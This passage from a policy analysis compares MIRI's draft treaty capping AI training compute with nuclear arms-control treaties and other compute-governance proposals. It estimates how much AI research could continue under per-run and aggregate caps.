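The TTBT's protocol defined when several explosions counted as one. The MIRI draft counts fine-tuning and large searches for the best training settings as training runs, but its definitions do not specify whether compute from successive rounds of training on one model is added together. If it is not, a developer could train an existing model in ten rounds of 10^23 FLOP each, 10^24 in total, without breaking the post-training limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later rounds, but the developer could reasonably argue that the rules allowed them.

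In the months before the TTBT took effect, the United States fired large devices that the treaty would soon forbid. MIRI expects an AI agreement to take effect one or two years after it is proposed, and developers could spend that time on the largest training runs they could manage. They would have a stronger reason to rush than the weapons laboratories did, because they could keep using the models, while the laboratories kept only the measurements from their last big tests.

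### How the draft reads START

The commentary is less accurate about START. Scher and colleagues describe it as limiting the size of the two countries' nuclear stockpiles, and as requiring each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The number is right for warheads that START attributed to deployed missiles and bombers:

United States: 10,563 − 6,000 = 4,563

Soviet Union: 10,271 − 6,000 = 4,271

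But neither country had to destroy those warheads, and START did not limit how many each country kept in storage. One of the draft's footnotes correctly describes the ceiling as a limit on deployed warheads.

The mistake matters because the draft would require more than START did. Governments would have to account for every chip in every cluster above the size limit, including spare and broken ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better precedent for that, since its members had to declare all their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection.

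START is a good precedent for declaring equipment and gathering it in known places. The two sides exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons and diagrams of the sites. The treaty kept missile bases apart from space-launch sites, much as the MIRI draft asks governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers. START also confined road-mobile missiles, most of the time, to small areas with no more than ten launchers each, so that the other side could count them. However, it gave the two governments seven years to make their cuts, and they already owned the few thousand missiles and bombers involved. The MIRI draft would give governments four months to track down chips that belong to private companies.

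Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could work in stages, starting with clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then those above 10,000 over the next thirty. They compare this with the 1963 test ban, which left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. They acknowledge that staging would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

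The draft's oldest precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the main naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. It suits AI caps better than either nuclear treaty in one respect, because it limited both the size of each ship and the size of each fleet. A new battleship could displace no more than 35,000 tons, and Britain and the United States could each keep no more than 525,000 tons of battleships. For cruisers, the treaty set a maximum size of 10,000 tons but no total. The navies then competed to build cruisers of that size until a 1930 treaty limited total cruiser tonnage as well.

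The commentary also compares its two-member council with the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear inspections and has 35 members, none with a veto. But the United States and China can each block the other on the council, which makes it more like the joint commissions that handled disputes under SALT and START. Those commissions could discuss a suspected violation for years without resolving it.

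### Proposals with other models

Miotti (2023) proposed the same limit of 10^24 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, two years before the MIRI draft. His treaty would ban developing, possessing or using AI systems above the limit. Governments would have had to withdraw models already on sale, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which outside researchers think took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Miotti drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closer match for a ban on possession, since the NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

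Above a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed rules on matters such as security and outside audits. Member states would review the main limit at least once a year, and Miotti expected both numbers to fall as algorithms improved. Governments would report where large concentrations of advanced chips were, but could own any number of chips. Counting rules are easy to get wrong. His text defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so read literally, it leaves out the 16-bit and 8-bit operations that developers mostly use to train large models.

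*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would build limits into the hardware. In one version, each chip has a licence for a fixed number of operations, after which its owner has to apply for another. The authorities could halt large training runs by refusing to renew licences, even on chips with no internet connection. In a more ambitious version, secure processors would pass along a record of the computation used for each part of a model, so that inspectors could add up the total.

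A limit on each chip cannot by itself stop a developer from splitting a large run among many chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this and also suggest limiting cluster size, but they note that researchers are finding ways to train large models over much slower connections. They also propose quotas on how many advanced chips each country can manufacture and how many each buyer can purchase. These quotas come closer to an aggregate cap than anything in the MIRI draft. They are modeled partly on the American system of yearly production quotas for controlled drugs. The paper draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for inspections, while accepting that the NPT did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

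Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, combines two kinds of limit in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). He would allow up to 10^27 FLOP of training, a thousand times MIRI's limit, because he wants this cap to prevent runaway superintelligence and would manage less powerful systems by other means. The cap applies to all the computation that goes into a neural network, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting the network's training into several rounds.

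Aguirre's second limit restricts how fast a finished AI system can run, to 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000

The rule limits how many chips a company can use for one system, so a company could own more if it used the rest for separate systems. Neither the TTBT nor START had an equivalent, because neither restricted how a country could use the weapons it was allowed to keep.

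| Proposal | Limit on training | Rule for hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP per run; 10^23 for post-training | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP, with a ban on possession and use above it | Governments report large concentrations of chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A limit built into chips, at a level set by an international body | Quotas for chip production and purchases |
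| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP per neural network | 10^20 operations per second per running system |

### Limits that governments have enacted

No government has enacted a per-run cap. The European Union and California have only reporting thresholds, both higher than MIRI's limit. A company that passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

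California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above that level must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The EU also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks, as well as describe them. California's law counts any later fine-tuning towards the 10^26, which is a clear rule for adding up training that the MIRI draft could adopt.

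The American chip-export rule of January 2025 gave most countries an import quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores 15,824, so the quota worked out at:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100-equivalents

The quota excluded small orders and chips that a country already had. START, by contrast, counted every deployed missile and bomber, regardless of when the country had built it.

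When the Commerce Department abandoned the rule, it said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. START set equal limits for both sides, and each stood to gain from the other's cuts. The countries under the chip quota had no such bargain with the United States.

### From holdings to run size

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes caps on total operations from caps on hardware. The number of chips and how long they run determine the total operations. The table shows how many H100-equivalents would reach each limit in a 90-day run, and how many runs of that size an owner of 100,000 of them could complete in a year, assuming that chips work at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak.

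| Size of run (FLOP) | Where the number comes from | H100-equivalents needed for a 90-day run | Runs a year on 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's approval tier | 3 | 125,000 |
| 10^24 | MIRI's cap | 325 | 1,250 |
| 10^25 | EU reporting threshold | 3,250 | 125 |
| 10^26 | California reporting threshold | 32,500 | 12 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's cap | 325,000 | 1 |

To keep 90-day runs below 10^24 FLOP with a hardware limit alone, governments would have to restrict each developer to about 325 H100-equivalents. A developer that trained for half a year could still use twice as much compute. The abandoned American quota would have been far too loose, since a country with 50,000 H100-equivalents could do a run of about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

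A per-run cap alone has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't limit the number of runs. An owner of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run at MIRI's cap every seven hours, or about 1,250 a year, while the United States averaged 17 nuclear tests a year in the first decade under the 150-kiloton limit. Most owners would use many of their chips to serve customers, but even a tenth of that capacity would allow 125 runs a year at the cap. Each nuclear test also destroyed a device and needed a new shaft or tunnel, whereas chips can be reused for the next training run.

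The MIRI draft deals with this by requiring approval for each run above 10^22 FLOP, limiting the techniques developers can use, and restricting research into better algorithms. The approvals could limit the number of runs if inspectors refused many of them. If inspectors approved every run that used a permitted technique, the number of runs would depend on how many chips the developer had.

Governments could instead set a FLOP budget that renews at regular intervals, an option that *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* mentions. With a yearly budget of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could do ten runs at MIRI's cap or a thousand at a hundredth of it. Kissinger rejected a similar quota on nuclear tests in 1974, partly because nobody could verify it. A FLOP budget would also be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to add up every run, including small ones,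 and distinguish them from ordinary use of finished models.

### Is a training run like a nuclear test?

Scher and colleagues base their comparison on size. More capable models, which they consider more dangerous, have generally needed larger training runs, just as more powerful warheads needed larger explosions for a full test. Test explosions and large training runs are also expensive and planned in advance, and engineers can estimate their size beforehand.

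The main reason to limit FLOP is that developers can calculate it before training. MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but developers find this out only after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous system. The TTBT's negotiators limited yield for a similar practical reason. Monitors could estimate it from a distance while the weapon's design remained secret.

The comparison between nuclear tests and training runs is weakest in what each leaves behind, because a training run produces the model itself. A per-run cap therefore keeps developers from having the larger model at all, while the TTBT let the United States build warheads larger than any it could test. An unexpected result is also more serious in a training run. The 1954 Castle Bravo test released two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted, because they had overlooked a reaction in one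 of the materials. The fallout harmed people on nearby islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, but the explosion had destroyed the device. An AI model that turned out more capable than its developers expected would still exist, and someone could copy or steal it.

A FLOP ceiling also loosens over time, unlike one in kilotons. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and thinks the recent trend is much faster. At a factor of three, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would after t years permit models as capable as those that now need:

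10^24 × 3^t FLOP

That is 9 × 10^24 after two years and about 2.4 × 10^26 after five. The hardware limit would weaken at the same rate. After three years, a cluster with less than one H100-equivalent could do what now takes 16:

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6

The draft addresses this with a restriction on research, which aims to slow the trend, and a procedure for lowering the limits. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The TTBT needed nothing similar. A government that had agreed to one FLOP limit might well resist a lower one, especially if its own companies had the most to lose.

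FLOP can also miss part of what makes a finished model capable. Developers can often get better results from the same model by giving it more computing time per question or connecting it to other software. MIRI accepts that researchers understand these effects less well than those of the main training run. It cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who has criticised compute thresholds because a small model with good data and algorithms can outperform a larger one. Her criticism applies to any FLOP limit, whether or not its supporters compare it with the TTBT.

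Other critics object to treating AI like a weapon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments cannot keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. They would rather make society better at withstanding misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that even where defenders eventually win, they may start too late. Both sides accept that the cost is falling, but they disagree about whether governments could slow the fall and how dangerous AI systems could become if nobody tried.

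The nuclear treaties also offer little guidance on regulating private companies. The governments that signed the TTBT and START controlled the weapons, and hardly anyone outside the armed forces and the laboratories depended on them. AI developers are mostly private and sell their models to the public. Scher and colleagues instead cite a 1998 US law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms, and amendments to the US Clean Air Act that carried out an international agreement to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Both show that a treaty can bind private industry. However, the manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals could sell substitutes, which an AI company under a strict cap might not have.

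Uranium enrichment may be a closer comparison than nuclear testing. Aguirre compares AI chips with enriched uranium because both are scarce and hard to make, but in the arithmetic above the chips are more like the centrifuges that produce it. The number of centrifuges and how long they run determine how much material they produce for a reactor or a bomb, and the same centrifuges can then make more.

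The 2015 agreement with Iran, mentioned in the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, limited uranium enrichment in several ways at once. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and use only about 5,000 centrifuges to make it. Negotiators chose these limits so that Iran, if it broke the agreement, would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise set chip limits based on how long a country would need to complete a forbidden training run. But the calculation for Iran relied on the amount of enriched uranium in a bomb, which physicists know well, whereas MIRI says nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligent system.

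## How much AI research can continue beneath a per-run cap?

A per-run cap would stop an AI company's largest training runs, but these use only a small part of its research computing. Most of the rest goes into experiments, many of them small enough to continue under the cap of 10^24 FLOP that MIRI proposes. The one systematic study of the question covers 36 techniques, each of which took less than that to develop. It is harder to say how useful such techniques would be to a developer who could never use them in a larger run.

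### Where the research computing goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of models the company released or announced, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went into trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that never came out.

The estimate depends on rough assumptions. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents spread the cost of research computing over "multiple years", which Epoch assumed meant two. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The one-tenth share could therefore be far off, but final runs would make up half of the spending only if they cost five times as much as Epoch estimates.

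Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those costs with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the Allen Institute for AI's measurements of its own chip use while the American non-profit laboratory built the Olmo 3 models.

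| Developer | Period | Research computing | Share used for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute (Olmo 3) | Whole project | 8.3 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

The company figures measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

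Experiments took only about half of the computing in an earlier project at the Allen Institute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase since then to the number of stages in modern training, each of which needs its own trials. Olmo's developers used 68.5 per cent of the chip-hours on experiments in pretraining, the first and largest stage, and more than 91 per cent in every stage of post-training. Computing budgets have also grown. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025 and reports that the company committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds for 2026.

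These shares do not show how many experiments a cap would stop, because a large company can run a single trial of 10^25 FLOP. The big companies do not publish the sizes of their trials, but the Olmo figures allow a rough check. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. Pretraining the larger Olmo model took 1.05 million chip-hours, or about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have broken MIRI's cap. The smaller model took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP and would have been allowed. The experiments add up to about 10^25 FLOP, but probably few of them were as large as the final run they were preparing for, so the cap would probably have blocked very little of the research behind the larger model.

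### The experiments behind 36 techniques

Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher who later helped write the draft treaty, studied how much compute researchers had needed to invent today's AI techniques. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, both released in 2024. Barnett chose these models because their developers had described them in unusual detail, and he picked techniques the developers had used rather than those that other researchers cited most.

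For each technique, he estimated the total FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of the hardware where he could. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat them in about 28 hours.

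Barnett then asked which of the 36 techniques researchers could still have developed under various limits. They could have developed about half under a cap equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and about half under a limit of eight H100s per developer. He concludes that compute caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow" progress in algorithms.

His test is stricter than a per-run cap, because it applies the limit to all the runs in a paper together. Even so, none of the 36 reached 10^24 FLOP:

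| Total FLOP in the original paper | Number of techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | Dividing a model's memory among many chips |
| Below 10^21 | 9 | Transformer |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | 6 | Removing duplicated lines from training data |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | 12 | Training a model to predict several tokens at once |
| Above 10^24 | 0 | |

Two-thirds of the techniques took less than 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no permission.

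However, 13 of the 36 would not help a developer under a per-run cap, because they are only faster ways of doing the same calculation, such as splitting the work among more chips. They make larger runs practical, but a FLOP cap counts operations, and these techniques do not get more capability out of each one. The other 23 change the model, its data or the way developers train it. Only seven of those took less than 10^21 FLOP, and 11 took more than 10^22. A limit near the level of GPT-2 would therefore have stopped well over half of the techniques that matter most under a FLOP cap.

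Barnett points out that published papers leave out failed experiments. This would be a serious gap if each developer had a yearly limit on total FLOP, but it matters much less under a per-run cap, because a failed run doesn't reduce the compute allowed for later runs. A bigger problem is that he counted only the paper that introduced each technique. Other researchers often had to check later that the technique still worked in larger models. The final runs of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were checks of this kind, and both exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

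The study also leaves out post-training and whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret. It counts every technique equally, although the Transformer mattered far more than most. Excluding techniques that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop a technique rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical technique would need 10^24 FLOP in 2028, so a cap that would have stopped none of the past techniques might stop some future ones. But the researchers in the sample had little reason to use less compute. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller trials and abandon bad ideas sooner.

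### Predicting a large run from small ones

Even without a cap, developers cannot afford to try every idea at full size. They train a series of small models and measure each one's loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Loss usually falls along a regular curve, known as a scaling law:

loss = E + k × C^(−b)

C is the FLOP used in training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and k and b are constants that the developer fits to the small runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured b at 0.093 for a modern Transformer. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the removable part of the loss by about 19 per cent:

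1 − 10^(−0.093) ≈ 0.19

To predict a larger run, the developer extends the curve.

Meta used this method to plan Llama 3. Its engineers trained small models with budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and found the best model size for each budget. They extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which gave a best size of 402 billion parameters, and built a model with 405 billion. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that the small runs took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP altogether, less than 0.2 per cent of the final run.

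The engineers also predicted how well the finished model would answer a set of school science questions. They first predicted its loss on the correct answers, then converted the loss into a score. They based the conversion on their small runs and on older Llama 2 models, which had taken more computing to train than those runs. The finished model did slightly better than predicted.

Meta's use of Llama 2 resembles the way weapons laboratories check their simulation codes against old nuclear tests. Under a cap, researchers could use models from before the agreement in the same way, but those models would be a reliable guide only to techniques like the ones their developers had used. Scaling laws also have a weaker basis than weapons codes, because they are curves fitted to past results rather than calculations from separately measured physics. No accepted theory establishes how far beyond those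 results the curves will hold.

Small errors in b matter more the further the curve is extended. One group that Gundlach and colleagues cite found values of b from 0.092 to 0.106. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the lower value leaves 43 per cent of the removable loss and the higher leaves 38 per cent. At the lower value, a developer would need about four times as much compute to reach 38 per cent.

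AI researchers have drawn a wrong conclusion from small training runs before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from their scaling laws that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more training data. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow together. Other researchers later traced the mistake partly to the small size of the OpenAI models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but that the newer one is increasingly more efficient at larger sizes. At about 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, a developer who followed the older recipe needed 3.7 times as much compute to get the same result as with the newer one.

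DeepMind's experiments took about 10^23 FLOP in total, so they too would fit under MIRI's cap. But if researchers made a similar mistake about runs of 10^26 FLOP, nobody could lawfully discover it.

An unconfirmed prediction would matter less here than it did for warheads such as the W88, which the American military deployed based on an extrapolation. A developer under a cap can fully test any model it is allowed to train. Unconfirmed predictions would matter mainly to a government thinking of breaking the agreement, a company preparing for it to end, and the officials who have to set the cap.

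Scaling laws would give those officials limited help. They predict a model's loss, and MIRI notes that loss means little until someone ties it to real-world capabilities. They also assume fixed algorithms and data, but both are still improving quickly.

### Do new techniques help small runs as much as large ones?

An earlier study estimated that reaching the same pretraining result took about 22,000 times fewer FLOP in 2023 than in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which techniques produced this gain. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one improvement at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

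They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate measurements suggested 21.7. When they included other researchers' estimates for techniques they had not tested themselves, such as better data, the total was still less than 100, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

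The researchers argue that some techniques save more compute in larger runs. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the saving was about 350-fold, even for a Transformer trained by Kaplan's recipe. Switching to DeepMind's recipe and adding a few smaller improvements raised it to about 3,400-fold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, nearly nine-tenths of that total came from the switches to the Transformer and to DeepMind's recipe, which both save more in larger runs.

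Most of this result depends on extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest Llama 3 model has about 14,000 times as many. The researchers acknowledge that an LSTM might do better at large sizes if someone tuned it as carefully as developers have tuned Transformers. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the fitted exponents is wrong by 25 per cent. There is little other evidence on this question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another study of algorithmic progress, assumes that gains are the same at every size, but acknowledges that they might not be and leaves the question to later work.

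If Gundlach and colleagues are right, limits on compute could "substantially slow" progress in algorithms. This need not contradict Barnett, who estimated how much compute it takes to invent a technique, whereas Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much compute the technique then saves. The Transformer took little compute to invent and became more valuable as training runs grew. Under a fixed cap, researchers could still invent something similar, but its value would stop growing once developers reached the cap.

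Researchers might also fail to recognise a useful technique. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a technique may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small runs and help only in large ones. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would hide techniques that start to help above that level, but those could not improve a capped model anyway. The cap would still allow runs 25,000 times larger than all the experiments in the Transformer paper combined.

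*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have found techniques that suit large runs because growing budgets led them to plan for large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for techniques that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible but untested, since no leading AI company has yet had to work under a fixed limit on its training runs.

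### How soon could a capped run match a larger one?

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, the time a capped run needs to match a larger one is:

years = log(how many times larger) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

With a threefold improvement each year, a run at the cap matches one ten times larger, trained with the old methods, after:

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

With a sixfold improvement, it takes about 1.3 years. The table also gives the time to match a run 300 times MIRI's cap, which is roughly the size of GPT-4.5's training run if its chips worked at 40 per cent of their peak for a period in the middle of Epoch's range.

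| Yearly improvement | Basis | Years to match a run 10 times larger | Years to match a run 300 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Estimate for pretraining in small runs | 5.7 | 14.1 |
| 2.5-fold | Estimate for pretraining in the largest runs | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 3-fold | Common estimate for pretraining | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 6-fold | Illustration | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 10-fold | High estimate for all stages of training | 1.0 | 2.5 |

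All the estimates come from the survey of evidence by Cunningham and colleagues, who attribute the first two to Gundlach's team. The estimates vary widely partly because researchers cannot observe efficiency directly. They usually infer it from the improvement in AI models that growth in compute does not explain, and companies have released little about the compute behind their models since 2024.

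The threefold estimate probably overstates how fast pretraining would improve beneath a cap. It covers a period when training compute grew four- or fivefold a year, and some of the measured gain may have come from that growth. But the estimate leaves out post-training, where developers have recently made some of their largest gains. One estimate for the full training process is 3.5-fold a year, and another is tenfold.

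The effect of a cap depends heavily on the rate chosen. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep new models behind GPT-4.5 for about 14 years at a rate of 1.5-fold a year, but for two and a half years at tenfold.

### Post-training, inference and AI agents

Some improvements need hardly any pretraining. To turn a language model into a "reasoning" model, developers have it write many long attempts at problems in subjects such as mathematics. A program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although each answer takes more compute to produce. By the arithmetic above, that is about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

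The larger Olmo reasoning model took about 97,000 chip-hours of post-training, not counting an earlier stage that it shared with the ordinary version. Even if the chips averaged 20 per cent of their peak speed, which is high for this kind of work, that comes to:

97,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.2 ≈ 7 × 10^22 FLOP

MIRI's separate limit on post-training is 10^23 operations, so the work would have been legal. Most of the energy went into generating attempts rather than adjusting the model, so anyone drafting a cap would have to decide whether generating attempts counts as training. The post-training limit also applies to models from before the agreement, so researchers could keep improving even the largest of them, though bigger projects would need approval.

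A per-run cap barely restricts inference, the use of finished models. Inference is a growing part of AI research because companies now use AI agents to write and test code. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the company as handing a growing share of AI development to its own AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues report some of its figures. The lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers on decisions about how to proceed in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. Anthropic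 was assessing its own product, and lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, but the trend is consistent with OpenAI's.

Results on efficiency work are more mixed. According to the developers' own reports, the latest models generally beat humans who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging tasks. METR, which tests AI agents, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. METR's curve for the agents comes from a single run, so the level at which they stalled could easily change with another attempt or a newer model.

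Agents may be especially good at efficiency work because a computer can check the result quickly. But some of these gains are limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can at most become twice as fast. It would still perform the same number of operations, so the speedup would make a capped run cheaper without making the resulting model more capable. Agents would weaken a cap more if they found better model designs or training methods, which take longer to test. Whether such discoveries could speed up further discoveries while the stock of chips stays fixed is a question for limits on total compute.

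### MIRI's restrictions on research

MIRI could try to offset better algorithms just by lowering its cap. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, officials would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year to keep the most capable permitted model from improving. After a little over four years, the cap would have fallen from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week. Inspectors would then have to look for forbidden runs in clusters too small to require registration under the draft.

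Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer and research that would make compliance with the agreement harder to check. New ways of training one model on chips in many places would be an obvious example of the second kind.

MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble on two assumptions. The first is that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligent system with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would allow only algorithms from before that date. The second assumption is that later secret research will not make 10^22 FLOP enough, since nobody would check runs below that level. MIRI does not know whether either assumption is right, so it keeps both thresholds adjustable. It sets them low at first because a threshold that is too high could be disastrous, whereas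 governments could later restore the benefits lost by setting one too low.

The most practical objection is that inspectors could not find much of the forbidden research by monitoring chips. Most of the techniques in Barnett's study took so little compute that researchers could have developed them on an unregistered cluster in a week or less. Scher and colleagues accept that chip monitoring is not enough and would also rely on legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers. The nuclear treaties offer no model for this part of the plan because neither the TTBT nor the CTBT restricts calculation or design work.

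Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as forbidden research. A method that reduces the compute needed to run a model may also reduce the compute needed to train one, and the same experiment could serve a company that wants a better translation program and a government that wants a more powerful general system. A broad ban would stop much harmless work, while a narrow one would let researchers avoid it by relabeling what they do. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence much more dangerous, but someone who thinks that danger is remote has little reason to do the same.

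Enforcement would become harder still if AI systems learned to do this research on their own. Some models that the draft would leave in use already help with AI research. MIRI acknowledges that governments would find the restrictions harder to verify if models capable of automated research spread widely. This gives MIRI a reason to want an agreement soon, but it also means a ban designed around human researchers may not work for long.

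The two safeguards can also conflict, because banning research makes it harder to adjust the threshold. Officials need to know how much capability the best current methods can get from a given number of FLOP, and today they can learn much of this from published papers and models. Under a ban, anyone who continued the research would have good reason to hide their results, and officials might not discover that a threshold had become too high until someone had trained a dangerous model beneath it.

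## Would a limit on total compute restrain that research?

An aggregate compute cap would restrain AI research more than a per-run cap does, because a developer could add experiments only by taking chips from other work. But progress might still speed up under a freeze at present holdings. If AI systems learn to do AI research well, each software improvement would let developers get more research out of the same chips.

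### Competition for the same chips

An AI company uses its chips for large training runs, experiments, answering customers and, increasingly, running AI agents that do research. At present all four uses can grow together. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

Under a cap, one use of compute can grow only if another shrinks. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents that wanted to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about 32,500 of them, or a third of its capacity. To free them, it could postpone experiments, or serve fewer customers and lose some of the revenue that pays for the research.

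The cap would not determine how a company divides its chips between research and customers. A company that used 30 per cent of its chips for research could more than triple its research computing by giving up its customers, without acquiring any more chips. That increase is about as large as a year of growth at the recent rate. Few companies could afford this for long, but a government that wanted a lead in AI might pay them to do it.

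AI agents could turn even a modest share of the chips into a very large research staff. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large. OpenAI has enough computing capacity to generate roughly 10^13 tokens a day, and AI agents in one set of research tests produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day:

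10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

They put the uncertainty at a factor of ten either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems are as good as expert researchers, that they need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and that no capacity is used to serve customers. But at the central figure of 20 million, a tenth of the capacity would still support 2 million. These AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

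### Freezing holdings or reducing them

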